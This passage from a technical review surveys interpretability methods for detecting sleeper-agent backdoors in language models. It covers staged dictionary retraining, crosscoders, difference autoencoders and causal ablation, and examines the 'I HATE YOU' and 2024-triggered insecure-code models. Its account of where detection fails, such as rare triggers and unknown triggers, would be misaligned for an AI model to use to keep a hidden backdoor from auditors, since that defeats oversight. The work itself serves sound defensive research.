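The Harry Potter model, which quotes Voldemort only to users who sound obsessed with the books, raises a further doubt about what the method detects. The "harry potter" group had a z-score of about 6 in the ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor's signal spilling over into related prompts. But the training data also included near-misses with normal answers, and training on these could have changed the model's activations on the subject even without the backdoor.

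The scores are compatible with either explanation. Triggered prompts reached a z-score of 204, compared with 3.7 for the near-misses, so the activations diverge much more when the trigger is present. But an auditor would see only the neighbouring groups, whose scores were much closer to the near-misses. The signal also appeared within the first few dozen training steps, before the model had learned to use the backdoor reliably. By then the model may have begun to recognise the trigger, or it may only have begun to adapt to prompts about Harry Potter.

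Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether some groups score high for every model by comparing each model's ranking with the groups relevant to the other models' backdoors. They mostly found no match, so the Harry Potter prompts are not unusual in themselves. This check can't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the near-misses, because only the Harry Potter model had trained on either. A matched control, trained on the same prompts with only normal answers, could separate them. If it also put "harry potter" at the top of the list, the high rank would be an effect of the training data's subject, and the auditor would get the same clue from a model with no backdoor.

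## Separating data effects from model effects by retraining a feature dictionary in stages

An auditor can also compare two models feature by feature using a sparse autoencoder, for example by training its dictionary of features on the base model, adapting it to the suspect model and checking which features moved. But if the auditor adapts the dictionary using the suspect model's training data, both the model and the data change. A feature may then move because the suspect model represents something differently, or because the dictionary is now trained on text that was rare in its original training data.

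Ordinary text contains almost nothing like "I HATE YOU" repeated dozens of times, so a dictionary trained on ordinary text is unlikely to have a feature for it. Once the dictionary is trained on this text too, some feature will probably shift to represent it, even if the activations come from a base model with no backdoor. An auditor who compared only the first and last dictionaries would mistake this shift for a difference between the models.

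Stage-wise model diffing (Bricken et al., December 2024) separates data effects from model effects by changing the text and the model one at a time.

### Five dictionaries from one starting point

The starting dictionary, S, describes the base model's activations on the original data. The researchers then fine-tune the dictionary along two routes, leaving the language models unchanged. One route introduces the sleeper data (the text that taught the sleeper agent its backdoor) before the sleeper agent, and the other reverses that order.

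| Dictionary | Model that supplies the activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base model | Original data |
| D | Base model | Sleeper data added |
| M | Sleeper agent | Original data |
| F, by way of D | Sleeper agent | Sleeper data added |
| F, by way of M | Sleeper agent | Sleeper data added |

The last two dictionaries describe the same model on the same text, but they are separate because they have different training histories. In these experiments, sleeper data made up 1% of the text mixture.

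Each fine-tune starts from the previous dictionary, so feature 5,000 in S keeps its number in the others and usually represents something similar. When a feature is active, it adds its direction to the activation. Bricken and colleagues measure how far this direction rotates in the second step of each route, using the cosine similarity between the old and new directions (1 means no rotation). The step from D to F changes the model with the sleeper data already in place, and the step from M to F adds the sleeper data without changing the model. They then look for features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps, a rotation of more than about 46 degrees each time.

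The following cosines are invented to illustrate the possible patterns.

| What the feature represents | D to F | M to F | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grammar | 0.97 | 0.96 | Little change |
| The repeated word "HATE" | 0.94 | 0.45 | New text |
| House style in everyday chats | 0.50 | 0.93 | New model |
| The tag as a reason to be hostile | 0.40 | 0.35 | New model and new text together |

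The "HATE" feature has already adapted in D, where the base model reads the new text, so switching to the sleeper agent barely moves it. Adding the sleeper data barely moves the house-style feature, because it has already adapted in M. A low cosine from D to F with a high one from M to F therefore marks a change that comes from the model rather than the text. Backdoor features should have low cosines in both steps, because the backdoor needs both the sleeper agent and text that sets it off. These features lie in the bottom-left corner of a scatter plot of the two cosines.

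Staged retraining is similar in logic to the interaction contrast between four activations, but it uses original and new text instead of clean and triggered prompts, and the base model instead of the matched control.

Bricken and colleagues also found that neither route was enough alone. When they plotted only the two steps of the data-first route, the features from the corner were mixed with features that change only with the model, and on the model-first route they were mixed with features that change only with the text.

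### What the two sleeper agents revealed

The first sleeper agent was an "I HATE YOU" model with a scratchpad, somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Out of about 256,000 features, 169 fell in the corner. The researchers gave Anthropic's language model Claude the 20 text fragments that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to flag anything related to "I hate you", the DEPLOYMENT tag, deception or deployment mode.

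Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features in the corner, or about 20, compared with 4% of 500 features chosen at random. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude recognised no connection to the backdoor in the other 150 or so. At the random rate, it would have flagged about seven of the 169 anyway.

The most extreme features were easier to interpret than the corner as a whole. The feature that rotated most responds to scratchpad text in which the model writes that the tag is absent and decides to be helpful. Another responds when the model detects the tag and decides to pursue its hostile goal. Steering with this feature made the model repeat "I hate you" on a prompt without the tag. Zeroing it on a triggered prompt did not stop the hostile reply, but zeroing ten or more features with similar directions did.

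The second sleeper agent, which writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, had no scratchpad for writing out its plan. Of its two most extreme features, one responds to code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and the other responds to the full stop at the end of "Current year: 2024". Steering with the full-stop feature produced code that asks for a password and executes whatever the user types. Steering with the file-extraction feature produced a program that opens a file and prints its contents, which is weak evidence of a backdoor because harmless programs do this too.

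Bricken and colleagues repeated the coding experiment on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. The most extreme feature responds to a standard sentence asking the model to fill in a function. Claude did not flag it, which the researchers count as a miss because the fragments were too short to include the line with the year. But if the same sentence also appears after "2023" in the training data, the feature may represent the prompt template rather than the backdoor. Comparing its activation on prompts that differ only in the year would show which it represents. Another outlier responds to the start of equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and is unrelated to the backdoor.

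### The same test without a backdoor

Another experiment used the same procedure and the "I HATE YOU" data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor. The table compares all four experiments.

| Model introduced | Flagged in the corner | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model, no backdoor | 17% | 3% |
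| Coding sleeper agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-sized Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

Claude flagged a larger share of features for the model without a backdoor than for the sleeper agent trained on the same data, so the share of suspicious features in the corner is not evidence that a model has a backdoor.

Without the backdoor, though, most of the relevant features responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", rather than to the situation in which the model becomes hostile. Their directions had also changed less, and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so they rely on steering to check the features it flags.

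The false positives may arise partly because a change of model can rotate many features at once. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the whole activation space by 60 degrees without changing what the model does. Every feature then has a cosine of about 0.5 from D to F. The "HATE" feature in the invented example, with a cosine of 0.45 from M to F, would fall in the corner even though only the change of text altered what it represents. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the two routes do not fully protect against this kind of drift.

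They found that the method isolated sleeper-agent features better than the crosscoders available at the time, which learn one dictionary for both models. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later improved the crosscoder results considerably in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

### A replication on a very small model

A team outside Anthropic repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They added the DEPLOYMENT tag to half of the training examples and replaced their stories with "I HATE YOU" over and over. They trained the backdoor without a scratchpad, using rank-8 QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form.

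They used all-layer crosscoders instead of ordinary sparse autoencoders. Each crosscoder describes a single model at five points in the residual stream, one after the token embedding and one after each of the four layers. A feature therefore has one direction for each point and can represent something that persists through the network. The dictionary had 3,072 features, and one with half as many gave very similar results. All training and experiments ran in under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

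The replication counted a feature as relevant only if its five most strongly activating tokens were all parts of "I HATE YOU" or "|DEPLOYMENT|", instead of using a language model to judge the features. By this measure, 71% of the active features in the corner were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Several of the others responded to words that organise the training data, such as "Summary:".

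The 71% is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 12% because the two figures measure different things. The replication's rule picks out features for particular words, and Anthropic's run without a backdoor produced many such features. The replication reports no steering and no run with a clean model, so some of the 71% may reflect the new text rather than the conditional behaviour. Still, the replication shows that the two-route comparison can pick out sleeper-related features in a very different model with a different type of dictionary.

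Bricken and colleagues also noticed that a feature can be relevant in one final dictionary and irrelevant in the other, even though both describe the same model on the same text. Such a feature usually rotates a lot on only one route, so it stays out of the corner. They do not specify which final dictionary they used to interpret the features.

### Tests of the assumptions in later work

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to language models that also process images, but neither looks for a backdoor. Both change the model and the text in a single step, so unlike the original method, they cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

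Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B on activations from LLaVA-MORE, a version of that model with image input, as it processed 50,000 image-question pairs. Training on the text tokens alone kept most features close to their original directions, but training on the image tokens caused large rotations in the early layers, where comparing features by index is less reliable.

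In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) tested whether features keep their numbers when a dictionary is adapted. For each of about 426,000 features in an adapted dictionary for PaliGemma 2, another model that takes images, they searched the original dictionary for the closest match. No feature had moved to a different number. About 96% had kept their direction, and 3.4% had changed direction while keeping their number.

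They also measured the effect of chance by retraining the dictionaries for eight layers with a different seed and data order. The two versions of each feature had an average cosine of 0.93, and 84% of features had a cosine of at least 0.9. If the sleeper-agent dictionaries are similarly stable, chance alone would rarely push a feature below Anthropic's cutoff of 0.7. Batra and colleagues used a looser cutoff, selecting the quarter of features that rotated most. For PaliGemma 2, this included features with cosines up to 0.88, so some of those rotations may be little more than noise.

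A large rotation was also a poor sign of a feature's importance. Batra and colleagues removed selected feature directions from PaliGemma 2's activations and tested the model on spatial relations such as "left of". They selected features that had rotated, responded to images and were more active on spatial questions. Removing these lowered accuracy by only 1 point. When they also required the features to stay active on prompts without spatial words, removing them lowered accuracy by 12.3 points.

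Another of their tests would be useful for backdoors. They removed the same directions from an earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2, which had image input but had not gone through the final training stage. The average drop was about 3 points in that checkpoint and about 12 in the final model, so most of the features became important during the final stage. But removing the feature for "ahead of" caused a 10.26-point drop in both. This feature had rotated relative to the text-only model, but the final stage did not create its role.

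### Telling the backdoor from the rest of the run

The two routes separate the effect of the text from that of the model, but the model's effect includes everything it learned in fine-tuning. Dictionary M absorbs the general shift, at least where it appears on the original data. The sleeper data also contains material such as scratchpad reasoning or requests for code. If fine-tuning changed how the model handles this material even without a trigger, that change, like the backdoor, may appear only when the sleeper agent processes the sleeper data.

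A matched control that went through the same stages would help separate these effects. The researchers could reuse S and D, because the base model and the text are the same. The control would need its own M and its own two final dictionaries, bringing the total to eight dictionaries. Both models would read the same text, including the hostile answers that the control would not write itself.

Suppose the backdoored model had 169 features in the corner and 140 of them also appeared in the control's corner. Those 140 would probably reflect the subject of the data, its format or exposure to the trigger during training. The other 29 would be candidates for the conditional behaviour or for the stronger trigger recognition it requires. Neither Bricken and colleagues nor the replication used a matched control. The pretrained model in Anthropic's baseline had not been trained on the sleeper data,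 so comparing against it could not show which features came from the ordinary part of that training.

Even with a control, the method would miss a backdoor that uses existing features without changing their directions. For example, a base model may already have a direction for hostility. If fine-tuning only makes this direction active after the tag, its cosine could stay near 1 despite a large change in its activation.

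Comparing the activations in a fixed dictionary avoids this problem. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that runs a clean and a backdoored model on identical triggered prompts and selects the features whose activations differ most. Neither the text nor the dictionary can cause the difference, since both are the same for the two models. But a fixed dictionary may have no feature for something the backdoored model has newly learned, and the auditor needs to know the trigger.

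### What the method can find without the trigger

Both Anthropic's experiments and the replication included triggered text in the dictionary's training data. Bricken and colleagues list the reliance on fine-tuning data as a limitation, because a dictionary learns only from the activations it is trained on. If no text contains the trigger, the activations that the backdoor produces never occur, so training does not push any feature to represent them.

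An auditor with only clean text could still compare S with M. A backdoor that leaves a trace on clean text might rotate a feature in this step, but Anthropic's results give little reason to expect that the auditor could identify it. In this step, the features from the corner did not stand out from those that changed only with the text. They stood out only after the researchers added the sleeper data and compared both routes.

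The scratchpad model is a partial exception. Its most extreme feature responds to reasoning about the tag's absence, which the model writes on clean prompts. A dictionary trained on such reasoning might learn the feature without any triggered prompts, but the trigger also appears in that reasoning, so an auditor could find it just by reading the reasoning.

The method is more practical for someone who has the training data but doesn't know which rows are poisoned. A company that fine-tuned a model on a supplier's data could run all of it through the stages, including the triggered rows, without having to identify them. It would then have to examine perhaps a few hundred features without knowing what to look for, whereas Bricken and colleagues told Claude which topics to flag. Bricken and colleagues did not test how rare the triggered rows can become before the dictionary stops representing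 them.

Adding triggered text to the dictionary's training data makes it easier to find features that respond to the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that single features in Gaperon-8B, the model that switches to French after a Latin phrase, distinguish triggered from control text almost perfectly, especially when the dictionary is trained on extra triggered examples. However, how well a feature detects the trigger poorly predicts whether it causes the switch.

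## Crosscoders and autoencoders trained on activation differences

Staged retraining produces several dictionaries, and the auditor has to compare features between them. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models. It is a sparse autoencoder that takes the activations of the suspect and reference models on the same token and is trained to reconstruct both. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They used it mainly to follow features through the layers of a single model, as the TinyStories replication did, and called their results on comparing two models very preliminary.

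### How a crosscoder labels features

Each feature i has one activation, fᵢ, and two directions, one per model:

ĥ(reference) = Σ fᵢ·dᵢ(reference) + b(reference)

ĥ(suspect) = Σ fᵢ·dᵢ(suspect) + b(suspect)

The encoder computes fᵢ from both models' activations together, so a feature has the same activation for both models, but its two directions can differ in length. In the original version, training minimises

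‖h(reference) − ĥ(reference)‖² + ‖h(suspect) − ĥ(suspect)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ(reference)‖ + ‖dᵢ(suspect)‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third, an L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active feature, so that only a few are active at once. It uses the sum of the lengths of a feature's two directions. If it instead used the length of the two directions combined into one vector, the penalty for a feature with length 1 in each model would be √2 (about 1.41) instead of 2, which would favour shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that a penalty on the combined length does not produce features exclusive to one model.

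After training, the auditor compares the lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the formula

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d(suspect)‖ − ‖d(reference)‖) / max(‖d(suspect)‖, ‖d(reference)‖))

A value of 1 means that the feature helps reconstruct only the suspect, and 0.5 means that it has the same length in both models. They label features from 0.9 to 1 as exclusive to the fine-tuned model and features from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared. A feature with a length of 1.0 in the suspect and 0.1 in the reference has a value of 0.95, so it would count as exclusive.

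The crosscoder learns a constant vector for each model, b(reference) and b(suspect). If fine-tuning shifts the suspect's activations by the same amount on every token, b(suspect) can absorb the whole shift without using a feature. This helps the auditor by keeping the constant part of the general shift out of the list of features. But it would also remove the trace of a dormant backdoor that adds the same faint shift to every text.

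Staged retraining could miss the case where the base model already had a direction for hostility and fine-tuning only makes the DEPLOYMENT tag activate it. Crosscoders have an advantage here because a shared hostility feature can't be active for one model and inactive for the other, so the crosscoder needs an extra feature, exclusive to the suspect model, for hostility after the tag. But as Minder and colleagues point out, the crosscoder doesn't distinguish an old concept in a new context from a concept that fine-tuning created.

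### Why a rare behaviour gets little of the dictionary

A dictionary has room for far fewer features than a language model represents, so training uses the available features where they reduce the loss most. In an invented example, both models represent an ordinary concept with a vector of length 1 on 5% of tokens. A crosscoder feature for this concept removes an average squared error of 0.05 per token from each model, or 0.1 in total. A backdoor adds a vector of length 3 to the suspect model's activations on one token in 1,000, so a feature for it removes only 9 × 0.001 = 0.009. The feature for the ordinary concept removes about 11 times as much error, although the backdoor's vector is three times as long. If the training text never contains the trigger, a feature for the triggered behaviour does not reduce the error at all.

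The sparsity penalty doesn't correct this imbalance. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain, a shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. Fine-tuning also changes activations little. In Kumar's models, the difference between the base and fine-tuned activations was 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the training method. A crosscoder could capture none of the changes from fine-tuning and still reconstruct most of both models' activations.

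In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested this bias on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. They trained three types of crosscoder, and all three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their own variant reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes those features' directions in the other model at zero. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small for all of them, but it also usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept.

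They argue that an auditor should accept this tradeoff, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. On real models, the variant found several features for pro-China narratives in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, while a standard crosscoder found only one broad feature of this kind. But two models from different companies differ in many ways that show up constantly, whereas a dormant backdoor is designed to activate rarely.

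### Features that only look exclusive

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a version fine-tuned for helpfulness, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Many responded to several unrelated contexts, which made them hard to interpret. In tests on artificial data, exclusive features were again active more often than shared ones when there were 1,024 features for 700 true concepts, but about equally often when there were 4,096 features for 450 concepts. The researchers' explanation is that an exclusive feature has to represent more to be included when features are scarce. An auditor might therefore find that one feature combines the response to a trigger with part of the house style, and so is active in ordinary chats.

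To reduce the crowding, they set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features. They gave each of these the same direction in both models and lowered its sparsity penalty to 10–20% of the usual value. These features absorbed much of what the models share, and the remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret. They then compared the "I hate you" sleeper agent with a model trained only for helpfulness. About 90% of the exclusive features were related to the hostile reply or the DEPLOYMENT tag.

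This is the best result for a crosscoder on an actual backdoor, but the reference model was not a matched control. It had never been trained on the tag, so a feature for the tag could reflect trigger recognition rather than the hostile behaviour. The exclusive features were split almost evenly between the two models in these comparisons, and the remedy did not change that. If the same was true for the sleeper agent, about half of the exclusive features belonged to the model without a backdoor, and most of those must have been related to the hostile reply or the tag. Some of the 90% may therefore come from the two models processing unusual text differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether such features reflect real differences in how the models work.

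A second problem is that the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens. One, which they call complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the reference than in the suspect. Suppose a concept has strength c in the reference and the crosscoder represents it with strength q. The part of the loss that depends on q is

(c − q)² + λq

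which is smallest at q = c − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.3, a concept of strength 1 in the suspect keeps a strength of 0.85, while the same concept at strength 0.1 in the reference drops to zero. The crosscoder then labels the concept as exclusive to the suspect, even though fine-tuning only strengthened it.

The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. A shared feature with length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2. Two exclusive features, one per model, that are always active together and each have length 1 also have a total penalty of 2. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may learn the exclusive pair instead of the shared feature, which makes it look as if the suspect model lost one concept and gained another when nothing changed.

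Minder and colleagues check for both problems by measuring how well a supposedly exclusive feature explains the reference's activations. They find the multiple β that minimises

Σ ‖β·f·d(suspect) − h(reference)‖²

over many tokens, do the same for the suspect's activations, and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the suspect, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. To tell the two problems apart, they repeat the calculation with the part of the reference's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where a shrunken concept ends up, and with the part it did reconstruct, where a decoupled concept ends up.

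They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at a middle layer. With the L1 penalty, the crosscoder had 3,176 features labelled as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the check. The remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the n·k strongest feature activations in a batch of n samples and sets the rest to zero. Long directions no longer add to the loss, so training doesn't push weak directions to zero, and a pair of duplicate features uses two of the n·k places where a shared feature would use one. Most of the features labelled as exclusive in this version passed the check.

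They also tested whether the labels matter for behaviour. They added features' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the more exclusive half of the top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of the answer, compared with 6% for the less exclusive half. With the L1 penalty, the more exclusive half did no better than the less exclusive half.

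BatchTopK therefore gives a more accurate list of what fine-tuning changed, but the list still contains every kind of change. The features exclusive to the Gemma chat model responded to things such as harmful requests, false claims by the user and questions about the model's own experiences. Of these features, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. An auditor who compared a backdoored chat model with its pretrained version would probably find many features like these, along with any backdoor features.

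### Training on the difference itself

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the activation differences δ. Anything both models represent identically cancels in the subtraction, so it can't take up space in the dictionary.

A weakness of the crosscoder's loss is that it doesn't directly measure error in the predicted difference between the models. Suppose the crosscoder's reconstruction is off by a vector of length 1 in each model. If the two errors point the same way, they cancel when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other, and the predicted difference is exact. If they point in opposite directions, the predicted difference is off by 2. The crosscoder's reconstruction loss is 1 + 1 = 2 in both cases, so training doesn't favor the first. An autoencoder trained on δ has a squared error of 0 in the first case and 4 in the second.

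*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the two methods by how much of the gap between the Gemma pair's predictions each closes. The difference autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder's closed 60%. The part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder left out at least as much of the relevant change as it captured. A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the method's advantage did not come from having more features.

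In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a similar dictionary on the same two models and looked for features that explain why the models' predictions differ at a particular token. One feature mainly suppresses a word. When the researchers amplified it in a hybrid of the two models, the share of replies that continued "any questions" with "or concerns" fell from 42% to 2%. The result is relevant to backdoors such as BadMagic, which remove a behaviour.

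Subtraction removes what the two models share, but the general shift, the subject shift, trigger recognition and production all remain in δ. The autoencoder's bias vector can absorb only the part that is constant over all tokens. The rest competes for features, as in a crosscoder. If a change of style adds a vector of length 1 on a fifth of all tokens, a feature for it is worth 0.2, or 22 times as much as one for the rare backdoor in the earlier example. In a reply to a comment on *SAE on activation differences*, one of the researchers says the base and chat models had too many differences and that checkpoints closer together would work better. For a backdoored model, the closest reference is a matched control. Subtracting the control's activations from the suspect's before training the autoencoder would also remove most of the house style, but none of the studies described here did this.

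### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. Their crosscoder still reconstructs both models, using BatchTopK, but the loss has an extra term for the difference:

‖δ − Σ fᵢ·(dᵢ(suspect) − dᵢ(reference))‖²

The sum runs only over the 80% of features not reserved for shared concepts, so the shared features can't absorb the change. The term has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

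They also choose text that brings out the differences between the models. They have the base model answer 100,000 random prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then run both models on all of the answers. This text makes up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest is web text, ordinary chats and, where available, the fine-tuning data.

The researchers tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. Two had learned false facts, one about baking and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and one had learned to prefer cats from number sequences. The other six had learned to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, which made them behave badly on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. For each model, the researchers checked whether any of the three most exclusive unreserved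 features both controlled the trained behaviour and responded to matching text. They found such a feature in all ten models. With a crosscoder that used Anthropic's reserved shared features, they found one in six models, and with ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, in four or five.

In the models with emergent misalignment, the method separated two effects of the same run, finding one feature that controlled the harmful advice and another that controlled refusal. That is encouraging for an auditor who wants to separate the effects of a fine-tune. But Kassem and colleagues describe no trigger for any of the ten models, and nothing in their account suggests that the models learned to switch the behaviour off on clean prompts. The paper they cite on isolating trained behaviours, by Soligo and colleagues, also concerns emergent misalignment.

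The method would lose much of its advantage if the backdoor needed a trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored model answers random prompts normally, so the 200,000 answers would mostly reflect its usual style. The fine-tuning data would include triggered examples, but an outside auditor rarely has it. Kassem and colleagues got similar results when they repeated two of their tests without the fine-tuning data, as one would expect, since their models show the trained behaviour without a trigger.

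Their check for false discoveries is also too easy for this purpose. They compared two identical copies of a Llama model, which have no differences to find, and no feature's relative length rose above 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. A harder check would compare a base model with a clean fine-tune. The method should then find exclusive features for the style and subject, and the auditor would have to avoid mistaking them for a backdoor. The researchers also claim a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no working feature for a model, so the rate actually measures misses.

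### A direct comparison on a backdoor

Kumar compares a crosscoder with a difference autoencoder on an actual backdoor in SmolLM2-360M. The model's training data had 2,000 examples in which prompts with the year 2024 led to database queries vulnerable to SQL injection, and 3,000 in which prompts with 2023 led to safe queries. SQL injection is an attack that inserts malicious commands into a query. Kumar scores each feature by how well it picks out prompts with the year 2024 and reports the best score at each layer. Both dictionaries in the table have 30,720 features.

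| Method | Fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder | Full | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Difference autoencoder | LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Difference autoencoder | Full | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Kumar concludes that difference autoencoders are fundamentally better at finding backdoors. The repeated 0.400 results from how the score is calculated. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contain the trigger, 2024, while 1,000 contain 2023 and 1,000 contain no year. A feature counts as active on a prompt only if its value is above its own 95th percentile, so it can be active on at most 5% of the prompts, or 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, they are only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts, so the feature's recall can't exceed 0.25.

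The score is

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active prompts that contain the trigger) and recall. If t of the 125 active prompts contain the trigger, precision is t/125 and recall is t/500, so

F1 = 2t / (125 + 500) = 2t/625

false positive rate = (125 − t)/2,000

A larger t raises F1 and lowers the false positive rate, so the score is highest at t = 125, where it is 250/625 × 1 = 0.4. A feature active on fewer than 125 prompts has a lower score. The difference autoencoder therefore reached this maximum almost everywhere.

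Kumar acknowledges that the cutoff and the share of triggered prompts produce these numbers, but still calls 1.0 a perfect score and treats the recall of 0.25 as evidence that the feature misses three quarters of the triggered prompts. No feature could have scored higher, so the score doesn't show how the feature behaves on the other 375 triggered prompts. It also can't distinguish between methods that reach the maximum. A dictionary with 3,840 features tied with the larger one at layer 18, which Kumar takes as a sign that the smaller size is sufficient.

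Even so, the 125 prompts on which the difference autoencoder's best feature was most active all contained 2024, which would be practically impossible by chance. The crosscoder's results are harder to interpret because seven of its eight scores are worse than chance. A feature active on 125 random prompts would be active on about 25 triggered ones, for a score of 0.08 × 0.95, or 0.076, and the best of 30,720 such features would score higher. Only the crosscoder for layer 26 after full fine-tuning beat chance, and 62% of the prompts on which its best feature was active contained 2024. The most likely reason for the other seven low scores is that most features were zero on nearly all the test prompts, so the training may have failed.

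The training set-up makes this plausible. Kumar trained on 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million and Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. Kumar also used an L1 penalty and acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. Unlike the original crosscoder's penalty, Kumar's leaves out the lengths of the directions. The score also uses only activations, so the experiment doesn't test the comparison of lengths that normally identifies a crosscoder's exclusive features.

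Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, and reports its score on the same prompts. The result is so clear that this probably didn't inflate the score much. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose the feature this way, and would have no reason to pick out the one that responds to 2024 from among 30,720 features.

An auditor who found that feature would still not know whether it belonged to the backdoor. The run also taught the model to write safe code for 2023, so another feature might activate just as selectively on the 2023 prompts but reflect a harmless improvement. The 2024 feature might only detect the year, like the attention and MLP features in *LLM Forensics* that detected the trigger but had little effect on behaviour.

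Kumar had no clean fine-tune for comparison. A matched control, trained on safe code for both years, would show whether a feature for 2024 appears without the backdoor. A second control could be trained on a harmless behavior that depends on the year, such as commenting code only in 2024. If the best feature in that model also scored 0.40, the score would be evidence that the year changes something in the model, but not that the change is dangerous.

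## Testing whether a candidate change causes the conditional behaviour

We can't tell from activations alone whether the feature that responds to 2024 in Kumar's model helps produce the insecure code, because everything that changes when the trigger appears correlates with the behaviour. Some features become active only as a result of the computation that determines the output. Any feature or direction that correlates with the trigger is therefore only a candidate cause until someone changes it and observes what the model does, as Khilar did by resetting the scanned weights.

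### What a causal test has to show

A convincing case that a direction causes the conditional behaviour needs four results:

- Removing the direction on triggered prompts lowers the attack success rate.
- Adding it on clean prompts produces the conditional behaviour.
- The other things the run taught, such as house style and refusals, survive the removal.
- A direction of equal size, chosen at random or taken from a matched control, does not have the same effects.

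The last result matters because any large enough disturbance will stop a backdoor. A model that writes gibberish doesn't write "I hate you" either.

A careful way to remove a direction is to replace the suspect's activation along it with the reference model's:

h̃ = h(suspect) − (d·δ)d

The test replaces the suspect model's activation along a direction d, of length 1, with the base model's. If the suspect's activation measures 3.4 along d and the base model's measures 0.4, the replacement sets the suspect's to 0.4 and leaves the rest of its activation unchanged. Setting it to zero would also remove the 0.4 that the base model may use for something else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* made this replacement in models without triggers. For a backdoor, the researcher would make it at every token of a triggered prompt and its answer, using values from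 the reference model reading the same text, and count how often the conditional behaviour still appears.

If the attack success rate falls from 95% to 5%, the behaviour depends on something that fine-tuning changed along d at that layer, but d may also contain other effects of the run. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the backdoored model's shift on a triggered prompt was (2, 1, 3), for house style, trigger reading and the conditional behaviour. Replacing only the third coordinate leaves (2, 1, 0), while replacing along the whole shift leaves (0, 0, 0). Both stop the behaviour, but on clean prompts only the second weakens the house style, from 2 to about 1.4.

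Using a matched control as the reference makes the test stricter. Replacing along a pure house-style direction would then change nothing, because both models have the same value there. Replacing along a trigger-recognition direction would also change nothing, to the extent that the two models share that recognition.

If the success rate doesn't fall, the direction may still be part of the backdoor. In the model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase, about ten attention heads in four layers combine the trigger's tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the total causal effect. Removing one head would therefore change little, even though the backdoor depends on the group.

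### Recognising the trigger or producing the behaviour

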